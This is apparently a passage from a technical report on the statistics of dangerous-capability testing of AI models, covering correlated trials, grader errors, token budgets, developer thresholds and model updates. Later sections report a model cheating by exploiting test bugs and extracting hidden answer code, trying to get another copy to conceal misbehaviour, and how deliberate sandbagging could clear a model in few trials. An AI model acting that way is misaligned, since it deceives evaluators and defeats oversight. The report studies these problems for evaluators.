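Different tasks can be correlated too. Kaur points out that safety benchmarks often contain many prompts based on a few templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective sample size is about 29 percent of the number of prompts. In *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), a data set of 25,028 partial solutions came from 500 questions. Its effective sample size is about 812 by the design-effect formula and about 1,300 when estimated by resampling whole questions.

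Clustering makes a tester more likely to see no successes. If a model's average success rate is 1 percent, 500 independent trials contain no success only 0.7 percent of the time. With ten runs on each of 50 tasks, ρ = 0.5 and beta-distributed success rates, that happens 23 percent of the time. Using the effective sample size of 91 in the formula for independent trials would give 40 percent, which is too high. Kaur therefore recommends the beta-binomial model, which produced the 23 percent figure, over putting the effective sample size into an exact formula.

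Published reports often omit what readers need for this correction. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports four flagged cases among 328 prompts. The evaluators sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Readers can therefore estimate how many prompts led to a harmful response, but not how often a user would get one.

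A shared environment can correlate the results of trials that have nothing else in common. Mustahsan and colleagues list rate limits, slow responses and retry rules among the sources of variation, and in their experiments they counted any run longer than 120 seconds as a failure. If a search service slows down for an hour, many trials in that hour may fail together. Suppose a team runs 500 trials in ten sessions of 50, and results within a session have a correlation of 0.05. The design effect is 3.45, so the 500 trials provide about as much information as 145 independent ones. The correlation is too small to notice, but it has a large effect because each session contains many trials.

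The order of the tasks has no effect on a test that runs the whole benchmark, but it can make a test that stops early give the wrong result. Suppose a benchmark lists 100 tasks from hardest to easiest, and a model fails the first 30 and completes the other 70. A tester who follows the list with the maximum bet will conclude after 14 trials that the model is below a threshold of 20 percent. If the tester shuffles the tasks first, the chance of 14 straight failures at the start is less than one in ten million.

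### Repairs

Teams can shuffle the tasks with almost no effort, and they can also randomly assign them to sessions and machines. They should decide before testing which technical errors make a trial void, because a team that decides afterwards may discard only the results it dislikes.

The simplest way to handle repeated runs is to average each task's results into one score between 0 and 1 and use that score as a single trial in a betting test. The number of runs per task must not depend on their results. With ten runs per task and a within-task correlation of ρ = 0.5, the score has 55 percent of the variance of a single result, so it carries as much information as about 1.8 independent runs. Fifty such scores are equivalent to about 91 independent runs, which matches the design-effect formula.

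When the correlation ρ between runs of the same task is 0.5, ten runs of one task give about as much information as 1.8 independent runs, so a tester who has enough tasks should run each one once. Mustahsan and colleagues compare two ways to divide 400 runs when differences between tasks account for five-sixths of the variance. Four runs on each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68 percent lower than 40 runs on each of ten tasks. Repeated runs make more sense when new tasks are expensive. If adding a task costs c times as much as running it once, the best number of runs per task is about √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ). With ρ = 0.5 and c = 25, that is five runs.

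Other corrections keep the individual runs and account for their dependence. optstop does this with a hierarchical model, and *evalci* (2026), a Python library, repeatedly resamples whole groups of related results to see how much the average varies. These methods can be unreliable with few groups. *GYROval* (2026) gives about 50 as the usual minimum for one common correction, and warns that with 11 to 20 groups, tests meant to err at most 5 percent of the time err 8 to 12 percent. Such corrections also assume a sample size planned in advance, whereas a tester can stop a betting test on task scores at any time.

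### The benchmark and the wider family

Some of this correction is unnecessary if the claim is only about the benchmark. The table shows the standard error of the average score for 50 tasks with an average success rate of 20 percent and ρ = 0.5.

| Runs per task | For these 50 tasks | For the family they came from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 points | 5.7 points |
| 10 | 1.3 points | 4.2 points |
| 100 | 0.4 points | 4.0 points |

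*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the uncertainty from repeated runs *prediction noise* and the uncertainty from the choice of tasks *data noise*. More runs reduce only the prediction noise, so they can make a claim about the benchmark as precise as the budget allows, but a claim about the family stays uncertain by 4 points until the tester adds tasks.

For a claim about a fixed benchmark, the tester can also save trials by never drawing the same task twice, as in *CELEUS*. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, the threshold is 20 percent, and the model has completed four of the first 40. If its success rate on the whole benchmark were exactly 20 percent, it would complete 16 of the remaining 60. The tester can therefore bet against a success rate of about 27 percent, rather than 20, on the next trial. The test ends when the tasks run out, if not before. If the model would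 complete exactly 19 of the 100, running them all shows that it is below the threshold on this benchmark, whereas detecting the same gap on the whole family of tasks takes more than 8,000 trials on average.

This method assumes each task has one fixed result. If results vary between runs, the tester can go back to drawing tasks with replacement, which remains valid.

Even the right-hand column of the table assumes that the 50 tasks are a random sample of the family, and few benchmarks are random samples. Benchmark designers choose tasks that are easy to score, interesting or available. As Milletarì and Kundu note, more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. Kaur compared two sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as much as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary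 use, and real attacks might look more like the test prompts.

The developer may also want to choose a favourable mix. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) simulates developers who declare what mix of tasks their system will face, and auditors who sample from that declared mix. The system should fail less than 5 percent of the time, but its true failure rate was above that limit in 421 of 500 simulated cases. These systems passed the audit 0.2 percent of the time when developers declared the mix honestly, and 46 percent of the time when developers tilted the declaration towards tasks on which their systems did well. A penalty based on the difference between declared and actual use brought the pass rate back to 0.2 percent, but only when the penalty's weight was ten times the value of passing. The penalty also requires someone other than the developer to observe the actual use.

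### Subgroups hidden by an average

A representative sample can still hide a serious problem in a small subgroup of tasks. In another of deVadoss's examples, a system fails 15 percent of the time on 1 percent of its tasks and 2 percent of the time on the rest, so its overall failure rate is 2.13 percent. It passes an audit of 400 random tasks 85 percent of the time and an audit of 1,600 almost always. Passing is the correct result, since the overall rate is below 5 percent. But readers may take the pass as evidence about every kind of task, even though an audit of 400 includes only about four from the subgroup with the high failure rate.

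To have an 80 percent chance of passing a subgroup whose failure rate is acceptable, the auditor needs 312 trials from that subgroup. If the subgroup makes up 1 percent of the tasks, a random sample needs about 31,200 trials to include that many. If the auditor can identify the subgroup and draw tasks from it directly, 312 trials are enough. deVadoss also divides the error limit among subgroups, which makes sense if the audit reports which ones pass. If the only claim is that all of them pass, the auditor can use the full limit for each, for the same reason that a tester can clear 20 prompting methods without a correction.

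All of deVadoss's data are simulated, so the figures show what such an audit would miss but not how often real systems have subgroups like this. In a test for a dangerous capability, the subgroup might be one class of software flaw that a model exploits reliably while failing at all others.

### When finite tests can certify a capability

The number of trials needed to test several subgroups depends on how much the subgroups overlap. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, ICML 2026) studies two kinds of capability claim. The first concerns a model's average performance in each of m environments, such as groups of users or types of task. Random sampling can test this kind of claim without any assumption about the model. But if the environments have nothing in common, measuring every average to within ε requires on the order of m/ε² trials. Measuring only the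 worst average requires the same order of trials, since any environment could be the worst.

The cost falls when one set of trials can serve many environments. Suppose 100 customers each use a different half of the same 1,000 tasks. The tester draws tasks at random from all 1,000 and, for each customer, counts only the results on that customer's half. Each customer's estimate then takes about twice as many trials as it would alone, but all 100 customers share them. In general, the tester draws from one common mix and gives more weight to tasks that are more frequent in an environment than in the mix. Wu and colleagues prove that the number of trials needed is at most of order

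(1 + V) ln(m/δ) / ε²,

where V, the *χ²-radius*, measures how poorly the best common mix covers the environment that it suits worst. For the 100 customers, V is at most 1. They also prove that the factor ln m is sometimes unavoidable and that the number of trials must grow with V, though the second result requires that no environment relies heavily on tasks that the tester almost never draws.

The same calculation explains deVadoss's 31,200 trials. If the tester draws tasks in their natural proportions, measuring the 1 percent subgroup takes 100 times as many trials as drawing from the subgroup alone. If the tester draws half the trials from the subgroup and half from the whole, measuring either one takes at most twice as many trials as measuring it alone.

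The second kind of claim is that a model follows a rule on every input, or breaks it on at most a certain number of inputs. For example, someone might claim that a model adds any two numbers below about one million correctly. There are about 1.1 trillion such pairs. A model that answers a million of them correctly might still be wrong on a block of about 275,000 neighbouring pairs. If the block's position is random, a million tests will all miss it with a probability of at least three in four, so a tester can't reliably distinguish this model from a perfect one.

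Wu and colleagues turn this argument into an impossibility theorem. For inputs of n bits, no tester with T queries can reliably count a model's errors to within M if T(2M + 1) is at most 2ⁿ⁻². This is true even if the tester chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers and knows that the model is a small logic circuit. A small circuit is enough because the faulty model only has to check whether the input lies between two values.

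The two results are compatible. If the million pairs are a random sample, finding no errors rules out an error rate above 3 in a million at the 5 percent level, but the hidden block makes up only 1 in 4 million pairs. Random tests can therefore put an upper bound on a model's error rate, but they cannot show that the model never errs.

A tester can certify a rule if the model's structure links the tested inputs to the others. Wu and colleagues give the example of a parity function, whose output depends on whether the number of ones in certain positions of the input is odd or even. Two different parity functions give different outputs on exactly half of all inputs. If a tester knows that the model computes some parity function, they can detect a wrong one using 20 random inputs with more than 99.9999 percent probability.

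A claim that a model's average success rate is above or below a threshold is of the first kind, so random sampling is enough to test it. The claim that no input unlocks a dangerous capability is of the second kind, and language models have no known structure that could be used as parity is in the example. Wu and colleagues expect their impossibility result to extend to neural networks but have proved it only for circuits.

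## What a success rate says about a written capability threshold

The tests in the earlier sections check whether a success rate is above or below a number, γ. AI developers mostly describe their danger thresholds in words, so someone has to choose which tasks and what value of γ represent those words. Both this choice and the scoring of the trials can introduce errors that more trials don't fix.

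### How developers word their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for three risks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is at High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. It is at Critical if, without human help, it can develop working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. A model is also at Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

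Anthropic's policy has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Anthropic recently reworded CB-2. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database of company policies, the old text was about helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the new text, a model reaches CB-2 only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. The new wording seems to set a higher bar, but neither version gives a number, so outsiders can't tell how far the threshold moved, or whether it moved at all.

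Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has Critical Capability Levels and, since April 2026, Tracked Capability Levels. The tracked levels trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards when a risk becomes significant but is not yet critical, according to the newsletter summary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. They work like the safety buffers described earlier. gentic.news, a minor news site, argues that if the only threshold is at the end of the scale, the evidence will tend to favour "not crossed", and that an intermediate level would tilt the decision towards caution.

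None of this wording includes a success rate, an error limit or a rule for when to stop testing. One way to reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI research is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, but that number is a speed measured over months rather than a success rate. Some developers do use rates elsewhere. For example, xAI's framework has set numerical limits on some model behaviour.

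OpenAI's framework also includes "indicative thresholds", which are scores on automated tests that the company sets in advance. These come closest to γ, but they only inform the decision, because the final judgment is "holistic" and considers all the available evidence. The framework also calls for tests with "high precision and high recall", meaning few false alarms and few false clearances, but gives no numbers for either. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 developers whose policies cover accountability, but only seven whose policies cover capability elicitation.

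### How developers reached their decisions in 2026

On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, then an unreleased model. The company based this on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed the model at Critical, the first time the company had done so. The results included a score of 100 percent on ExploitBench, a benchmark for developing exploits, according to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*. A perfect score is above any γ, but it only measures success on the benchmark's targets, while the written threshold is about hardened real-world systems. Experts had to judge how far the result applies to those systems.

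On one of the tasks Anthropic used to test Claude Opus 4.6 for autonomous AI research, the model was supposed to stay below a 100-fold speedup, but it reached 427-fold with one experimental set of tools. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical forum post, reports that Anthropic then based its decision on autonomy mainly on an internal survey of 16 people and on qualitative impressions. The 16 responses are not independent observations, because the respondents are colleagues who use the same model and talk to each other. The post credits Anthropic with being open about this, since the company said it was in a "gray zone" where it could no longer simply rule the capability out.

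For later models, Anthropic has relied on comparison with older ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, makes a similar comparison with Claude Fable 5. This saves a lot of testing, but the conclusion can't be more certain than the assessment of the older model. According to gentic.news, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 met CB-1 but not CB-2, and applied the protections for both anyway. A false clearance does less harm when a safety team applies the protections regardless.

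### What a tested rate can add

A δ-correct test can settle one step in such a decision. For OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks, an evaluator might choose 20 hardened systems and read "many" as at least five of them. The model might count as able to "develop an exploit" for a system if it produces a working one in at least 2 percent of attempts, with stated tools and a stated number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). To clear the model on this half of the definition, the evaluator has to show that the rate is below 2 percent on at least 16 systems. The other half, about new kinds of attack, needs its own test because meeting either half is enough for Critical.

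People will object to the five, the 20 and the 2 percent, so the evaluator should set these numbers before the test, as with any threshold.

The test can't show that these tasks track the danger described in the framework. Suppose one in five models that truly meet the written threshold would still score below γ on the chosen tasks. The test clears nearly all of these, which is correct for the tasks but not for the written threshold. It also wrongly clears up to 5 percent (δ) of the other four in five, so up to 24 percent of the models that meet the written threshold pass. Cutting δ to 1 percent lowers this only to about 21 percent. In this example, better tasks would help far more than a stricter error limit, so the money for extra trials is better spent on them.

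OpenAI's announcements about Astra also fit the states of a sequential test quite well. "Cannot rule out" describes a test that is still running, and a cautious developer treats the model as above the threshold until the test ends. OpenAI did roughly this when it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security controls. If OpenAI had stated γ and δ, outsiders could have checked what it would take to end the test. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new requirements, including safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of use. A tested success rate would work well as evidence for one of the premises in a safety case.

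OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that developers show their safeguards are sufficient before passing successive capability thresholds. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that they suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A tester can measure perplexity very precisely on a large body of text, so sequential testing would save little testing. The result is harder to interpret. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning, and that outsiders can't verify the values OpenAI has published.

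### Graders that make mistakes

A success in the data is really a trial that the grader marked as a success. Let s be the grader's sensitivity, the share of true successes that it recognizes, and let f be its false-positive rate, the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. If the model's true success rate is p, a fraction sp of all trials are recognized successes and a fraction f(1 − p) are failures marked as successes. The measured rate is the sum,

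f + (s − f)p.

The threshold moves in the same way. With γ = 0.02, f = 0.02 and s = 0.9, it becomes 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.02, or about 0.038 on the measured scale. A model that can't do the task at all has a measured rate of 0.02. If a tester ignores the grader's errors and keeps the threshold at 0.02, that model's measured rate equals the threshold, and at δ = 0.05 at least 90 percent of such tests never end.

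The test works with the corrected threshold, but it takes longer. With a perfect grader, clearing an incapable model takes at least 131 trials on average, because each failure provides d(0, 0.02) = 0.0202 of evidence. With the imperfect grader, the evidence per trial falls to d(0.02, 0.0376) = 0.0051, and the minimum rises to 516. The table shows how the minimum number of trials depends on the false-positive rate when s = 0.9.

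| False-positive rate | Threshold on the measured scale | Minimum trials to clear an incapable model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 percent | 146 |
| 0.5 percent | 2.3 percent | 253 |
| 2 percent | 3.8 percent | 516 |
| 5 percent | 6.7 percent | 1,051 |
| 10 percent | 11.6 percent | 2,035 |

These figures assume that the tester knows f and s. If the tester knows only that f lies between 1 and 2 percent, a safe test has to use the lowest threshold consistent with that range, 2.8 percent. If f is really 2 percent, clearing an incapable model then takes about 2,100 trials. If f could be anywhere from 0 to 2 percent, the safe threshold falls to 1.8 percent, which is below the incapable model's measured rate, so no number of trials will clear the model. The tester needs to know f to within about γ, and measuring a 2 percent false-positive rate to within 1 percentage point takes about 750 hand-checked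 failures.

Having a person check every reported success takes much less work than running more trials. In 146 trials of an incapable model, a grader with a false-positive rate of f = 0.02 wrongly reports about three successes. If the person catches all the mistakes, the false-positive rate drops to zero, and three careful readings replace 370 trials. The team should adopt this rule before the test. The check does not recover successes that the grader misses, and these cause false clearances. If the grader detects half of real successes (s = 0.5) and reports no false ones, a model that succeeds 3 percent of the time has a measured rate of 1.5 percent and would be cleared at an uncorrected threshold of 2 percent.

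A grader's error rates can also change with the model. A new model may write correct answers in a form the grader doesn't recognize, and the hand-checked answers of older models won't reveal this.

### Too little computing power

A success rate also depends on elicitation, since a model can fail because the tester stopped it too soon. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that fixed token budgets can systematically understate what agents can do, especially the newest agents. On AISI's cyber tasks, the 80 percent time horizon of the strongest models rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

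A limited token budget affects the longest tasks most, because they need the most tokens. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. An agent may therefore fail a long task only because it ran out of tokens.

The effect of a larger token budget depends on the benchmark. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gave six models far more tokens than usual, let them submit answers repeatedly, and replaced old parts of their working memory with summaries. The table shows how much the average score rose from the usual budget to the largest one tested.

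| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
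| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 tasks, and both of the large gains varied widely. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the usual budgets were already large. All six models were still improving at 10 million tokens on TerminalBench. All ten models that AISI had tested on its own short cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million, so the scores in both tests are lower bounds.

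Letting models submit repeatedly raised solve rates on every benchmark, by 17 points on Humanity's Last Exam. But evaluators then have to choose which submissions count. McFadyen and colleagues counted a trial as a success if any submission was correct, and solve rates on most benchmarks fell when they counted only the first or the last. Counting any correct submission makes sense for an attacker who can tell whether an exploit works. It makes less sense for someone asking for medical advice, who usually can't tell which answer is correct.

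Repeated submission also gives the grader more chances to accept a wrong answer. If a grader accepts 2 percent of wrong answers, independently each time, a model that never answers correctly will pass about 22 percent of trials with 12 submissions each. On Humanity's Last Exam, a language model graded the submissions, and most of the gain came within 12 or 13 of them. Some of that measured gain could come from grading errors.

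Larger token budgets add the most to a sequential test's token use when the model is incapable, which is the result a developer hopes for, because a failed trial usually uses its whole budget. At γ = 0.02, clearing an incapable model with 131 trials of 2.5 million tokens takes about 330 million tokens. The same total covers only six trials of 50 million tokens, and six straight failures only rule out success rates above 39 percent. The team therefore has to choose between a tight bound at a small budget and a loose bound at a realistic one. Early stopping saves trials on easy questions, and those savings are worth using for more trials at the realistic budget.

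One long run gives results for every smaller budget, because the tester can record how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. If a model tests below the threshold with a budget of 50 million tokens, it also tests below it with 2.5 million, provided the model doesn't work differently when it knows it has fewer tokens.

### Cheating and broken tasks

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and got three very different results. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

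| How METR scored the cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. If the threshold were 16 hours, the model would be below it by the first estimate and above it by the other two.

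More trials would narrow each interval but would not determine which row to use. Suppose a model is tested 100 times against a threshold of 20 percent, with 10 honest successes, 15 cheats and 75 failures. Its success rate is 10 percent if cheating counts as failure and 25 percent if it counts as success. Discarding the cheats gives 11.8 percent, but changes the mix of tasks by removing those the model cheated on most. In METR's case, discarding cheats left no data for several informative long tasks.

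A model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, so scoring cheating as failure can understate its ability. A tester who wants to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability could count every cheat as a success and check whether the model still scores below the threshold. If it doesn't, the tester can repair the environment and run fresh trials, or report the question as unsettled. How to score cheating also depends on the capability. If a model steals the answer to a large programming task, the tester learns little about whether it can write the program. But in a test of whether it can break into computer systems, breaking into the test's own files is fairly direct evidence that it can.

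Benchmark tasks can themselves be faulty. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were faulty, and the company withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate check of the whole set, which found 15 to 24 percent of tasks unsolvable, some because the tests demand the exact class names that the original programmers chose. Scores can also be inflated. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

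If 30 percent of tasks are impossible, a model that completes 25 percent of the rest scores 17.5 percent, which falls below a threshold of 20 percent. Even a perfect model scores only 70 percent. More runs make the score more precise but don't correct this error. Faulty tasks may also partly explain why scores on SWE-Bench Pro hardly rose in McFadyen and colleagues' tests when the models got more tokens, since a larger budget doesn't help with an impossible task.

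Testers usually find such faults by reading transcripts of what the model did. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* notes that agent evaluations depend on many pieces of software, any of which can fail, and that pass rates don't show how a model got its result. If a team removes faulty tasks, someone who hasn't seen the new model's results should choose which ones.

### Deliberate underperformance

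A model might also fail on purpose because it recognizes the test. OpenAI's framework calls this sandbagging and defines it as performance on evaluations that differs significantly from performance under real conditions. If a model with a true success rate of 40 percent deliberately fails 60 percent of the trials it could have passed, its measured rate is 16 percent. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.4 would lower the measured rate in the same way. A team can measure a grader's sensitivity on answers it has already checked, but it can't measure deliberate failure in the same way because it has no trials in which it knows that the model was trying.

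The error limit does not protect against a model that fails on purpose, because the model's success rate during the test really is below the threshold. Short tests make this deception easier. With a threshold of 20 percent and the maximum bet, 14 deliberate failures are enough to clear the model, and reviewers have only 14 transcripts in which they might notice something odd.

No public result shows how often current models do this in capability tests, and a model that did it well would be hard to detect from its scores. The 2026 evidence is about related behaviour. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the evaluation environment. OpenAI also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

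METR nevertheless found it reassuring that people had caught this. The behaviour was fairly overt, and OpenAI monitors the model's internal use and doesn't train the model on its written reasoning in a way that would teach it to hide its intentions, so METR expected that worse tendencies would also have shown up. METR said it might worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, because that model could have learned to avoid detection, and a test before release can't show whether a model has fewer faults or is hiding them. According to OpenAI's November account, a model that states in its reasoning that it intends to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves this out. The company says it now measures this during training and before release.

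Under OpenAI's framework, a team can respond to sandbagging with either an elicitation method that overcomes it or a conservative upper bound on what the model would score if it tried. The framework doesn't explain how to compute that bound, but the team could train several models to hide a skill they are known to have and measure how much of it elicitation recovers. If elicitation always recovers at least 60 percent of the original success rate, the team could test a new model against a threshold of 12 percent instead of 20. This only works if the new model hides its abilities no better than the models trained to do so, which becomes harder to believe as models improve.

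### Can a test set an upper bound?

Many people conclude from this that evaluations can show that a capability is present but never that it is absent. OpenAI's framework treats any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Attackers can spend longer than testers, use tools that don't exist yet, and afford larger token budgets as prices fall. A curve that is still rising at 50 million tokens doesn't show where it will level off.

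METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol supports this view in practice. METR judged that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It had no reliable measurement to base this on, so it relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable argument, and it is probably right about this model. But the upper bound came from the assumption that capabilities don't suddenly jump ahead of the trend, which is the assumption that a dangerous surprise would break. (OpenAI also had the right to review the report. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

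A δ-correct verdict of "below" is an upper bound on a success rate under stated conditions, and it can guide a decision. Suppose a team finds that a model writes working exploits for a class of systems in fewer than 2 percent of attempts, with 50 million tokens per attempt and any of 20 prompting methods. The developer can infer little from this about a government with a large budget and months to spend, but quite a lot about amateurs who would spend less and know fewer methods. Much of the worry about misuse concerns these amateurs. McFadyen and colleagues similarly say that results at high budgets bear on well-resourced actors and results at low budgets on everyone else.

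The strength of this reply depends on how well the tested conditions cover what the attacker can do. A team can improve the coverage with larger budgets and specialist help, or set a lower threshold to leave a margin for later gains. In AISI's cyber results, the time horizon grew about sevenfold with 20 times the tokens, which suggests how large that margin might be. AISI is also working on ways to predict high-budget performance from lower-budget runs and to identify the smallest budget that is still informative. If those methods work on new models, a team could base its margin on data instead of a guess.

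Problems for decision-makers usually begin when a result is reported without its test conditions. "Below 2 percent with 50 million tokens and these 20 methods" becomes "does not have the capability", which no number of trials can support.

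## What a certificate is worth after the model is updated

A certificate records how a model performed under specific conditions during a specific period. The company that serves the model can replace it without notice during a test, announce a new version later, or keep the same model and give it new tools or safeguards. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents software for checking whether an AI agent has got worse after such a change. It defines an agent as a model together with its prompt, its tools and the program that runs it, so a change to any of these produces a different agent. How much of the old certificate still applies depends on which part changed.

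### Silent changes during the test

Bhardwaj opens with a customer-support agent that sends 93 percent of tickets to the right department on Monday and 71 percent on Wednesday, because the provider has updated the model without telling anyone. The figures are illustrative, but a tester who reaches a model over the internet often can't tell which version they are testing.

Pilditch explains that AISI's optstop assumes the order of the results carries no information. An update during a test breaks this assumption because the later results come from a different success rate. Bhardwaj also assumes a constant rate, and advises testers to finish before the next update is likely. Following this advice makes an unnoticed change less likely but doesn't limit the error if one happens.

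The betting test assumes less, since its error limit holds even if the rate varies, as long as the rate stays on one side of γ. If the rate can cross γ, a result of "below" or "above" shows only that the rate was on that side at some point during the test, and it may have crossed back since.

Suppose a model that can't do the task fails 25 times in a row. With a threshold of 20 percent and λ = 0.625, the tester's money grows to 19.00 dollars. The provider then replaces the model with one that succeeds 40 percent of the time. The new model has a 60 percent chance of failing its first trial, and that failure would raise the money to 21.38 dollars, enough to clear the new model. This would not be an error by the test's definition, because the rate was below 20 percent for the first 25 trials.

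If the tester keeps the bet λ the same throughout and the test flags the model at trial n, the tester can also conclude, with a 5 percent error limit, that the average success rate up to then was above γ. To see why, let p_t be the success rate on trial t. That trial multiplies the money by 1 + λ(p_t − γ) on average, so dividing the money by the product of these factors gives a fair game, which has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. If the average rate over the first n trials is at or below γ, the product is at most 1, because positive numbers with a fixed average have the largest product when they are all equal. The tester's money is then no more than the money in the fair game, so it can reach 20 dollars only if the fair game does too. This argument fails if the tester varies the bets, and it still doesn't give the current rate.

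It is better to prevent the problem by testing a copy of the weights, or a dated version that the provider promises not to change.

### Contests between methods that drift

A search for the best prompting method can fail even if every change affects all the methods equally. *Best Arm Identification for Bandits with Shifting Means* (Zierahn, Koolen and colleagues, 2026) studies arms whose success rates rise and fall together, so the gaps between them stay the same. It shows that Track-and-Stop, the algorithm from the earlier section on contests, no longer works in this setting.

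Track-and-Stop can fail when conditions shift during testing, partly because it chooses the next arm, or method to test, by a predictable rule. If a team always runs one method in the morning and another in the afternoon, and the service works worse in the morning, the better method may look no better than the other. The stopping rule also fails. If it ignores the shifts, it underestimates the noise and can exceed its error limit. If it allows for a different shift on every trial, the test never stops, because the shifts can explain any set of results.

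Zierahn and colleagues pick each method at random with known probabilities. With two equally likely methods, a success counts as +2 for the first method and −2 for the second, and a failure counts as 0. The average score is the difference between the two current success rates, so a shift that affects both methods equally cancels out. The test adds up evidence from scores like these until one method is far enough ahead of every other. They prove that the error stays within δ even if the gaps vary, provided that the same method is always the best.

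This protection requires many more trials. In a simulation with gaps of 5, 7 and 10 points between the best arm and the other three, the method needed about 28,000 to 29,500 trials on average at δ = 0.1. Garivier and Kaufmann reported about 4,000 for Track-and-Stop with the same gaps and constant rates. Most of the increase comes from a U² term in the formula for the number of trials, where U is the largest possible size of an arm's average, here 1. With constant rates, the number of trials is proportional to the variance of the noise, here 1/4. With shifts, it is proportional to that variance plus U². Subtracting one half from every score would satisfy the same assumptions with U = 1/2 and, by this formula, cut the number of trials by more than half.

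If the methods drift separately, the tester can no longer identify which one is best now. *Best of both worlds* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2026; revised from a 2018 paper) allows any sequence of scores and looks for the method with the highest total over the whole test. The paper notes that nobody can identify the best method for the next trial, because the scores on that trial may be unrelated to earlier ones.

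Even finding the method with the highest total is hard. In the worst case, no strategy beats picking methods uniformly at random by more than a constant factor. A tester who drops weak methods early would miss one that starts to work after an update. With 20 methods and a 10-point lead for the best one, the bound proved by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues guarantees an error below 5 percent only after about 112,000 trials, though the bound is probably loose. They also prove that no strategy can be optimal both for stable methods and for methods that change arbitrarily.

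Knowing how the arms are related can reduce the testing needed. Maynard-Zhang, Jamieson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Non-Stationary Linear Bandits*, describe each arm by a list of features and assume that its average score is a weighted sum of them, with weights that may change on every trial. They warn that algorithms designed for constant rates "can completely fail" here. Their algorithm focuses on pairs of arms that could rank first and second, and they prove that its error falls at the best possible rate, up to constants. But it identifies the arm with the highest average over the test, and the safety team needs to know which methods work today.

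### New tools and safeguards around the same model

If the weights haven't changed, a team can keep more of its results. The earlier team had cleared all 20 combinations of five prompting methods and four sets of tools. If it adds a fifth set of tools, it has five new combinations to test. With success rates of 10 percent, a threshold of 20 percent and δ = 0.05, testing them takes at least 361 trials, whereas repeating the whole test would take at least 1,806. As before, the answer "below" needs no correction for the number of combinations.

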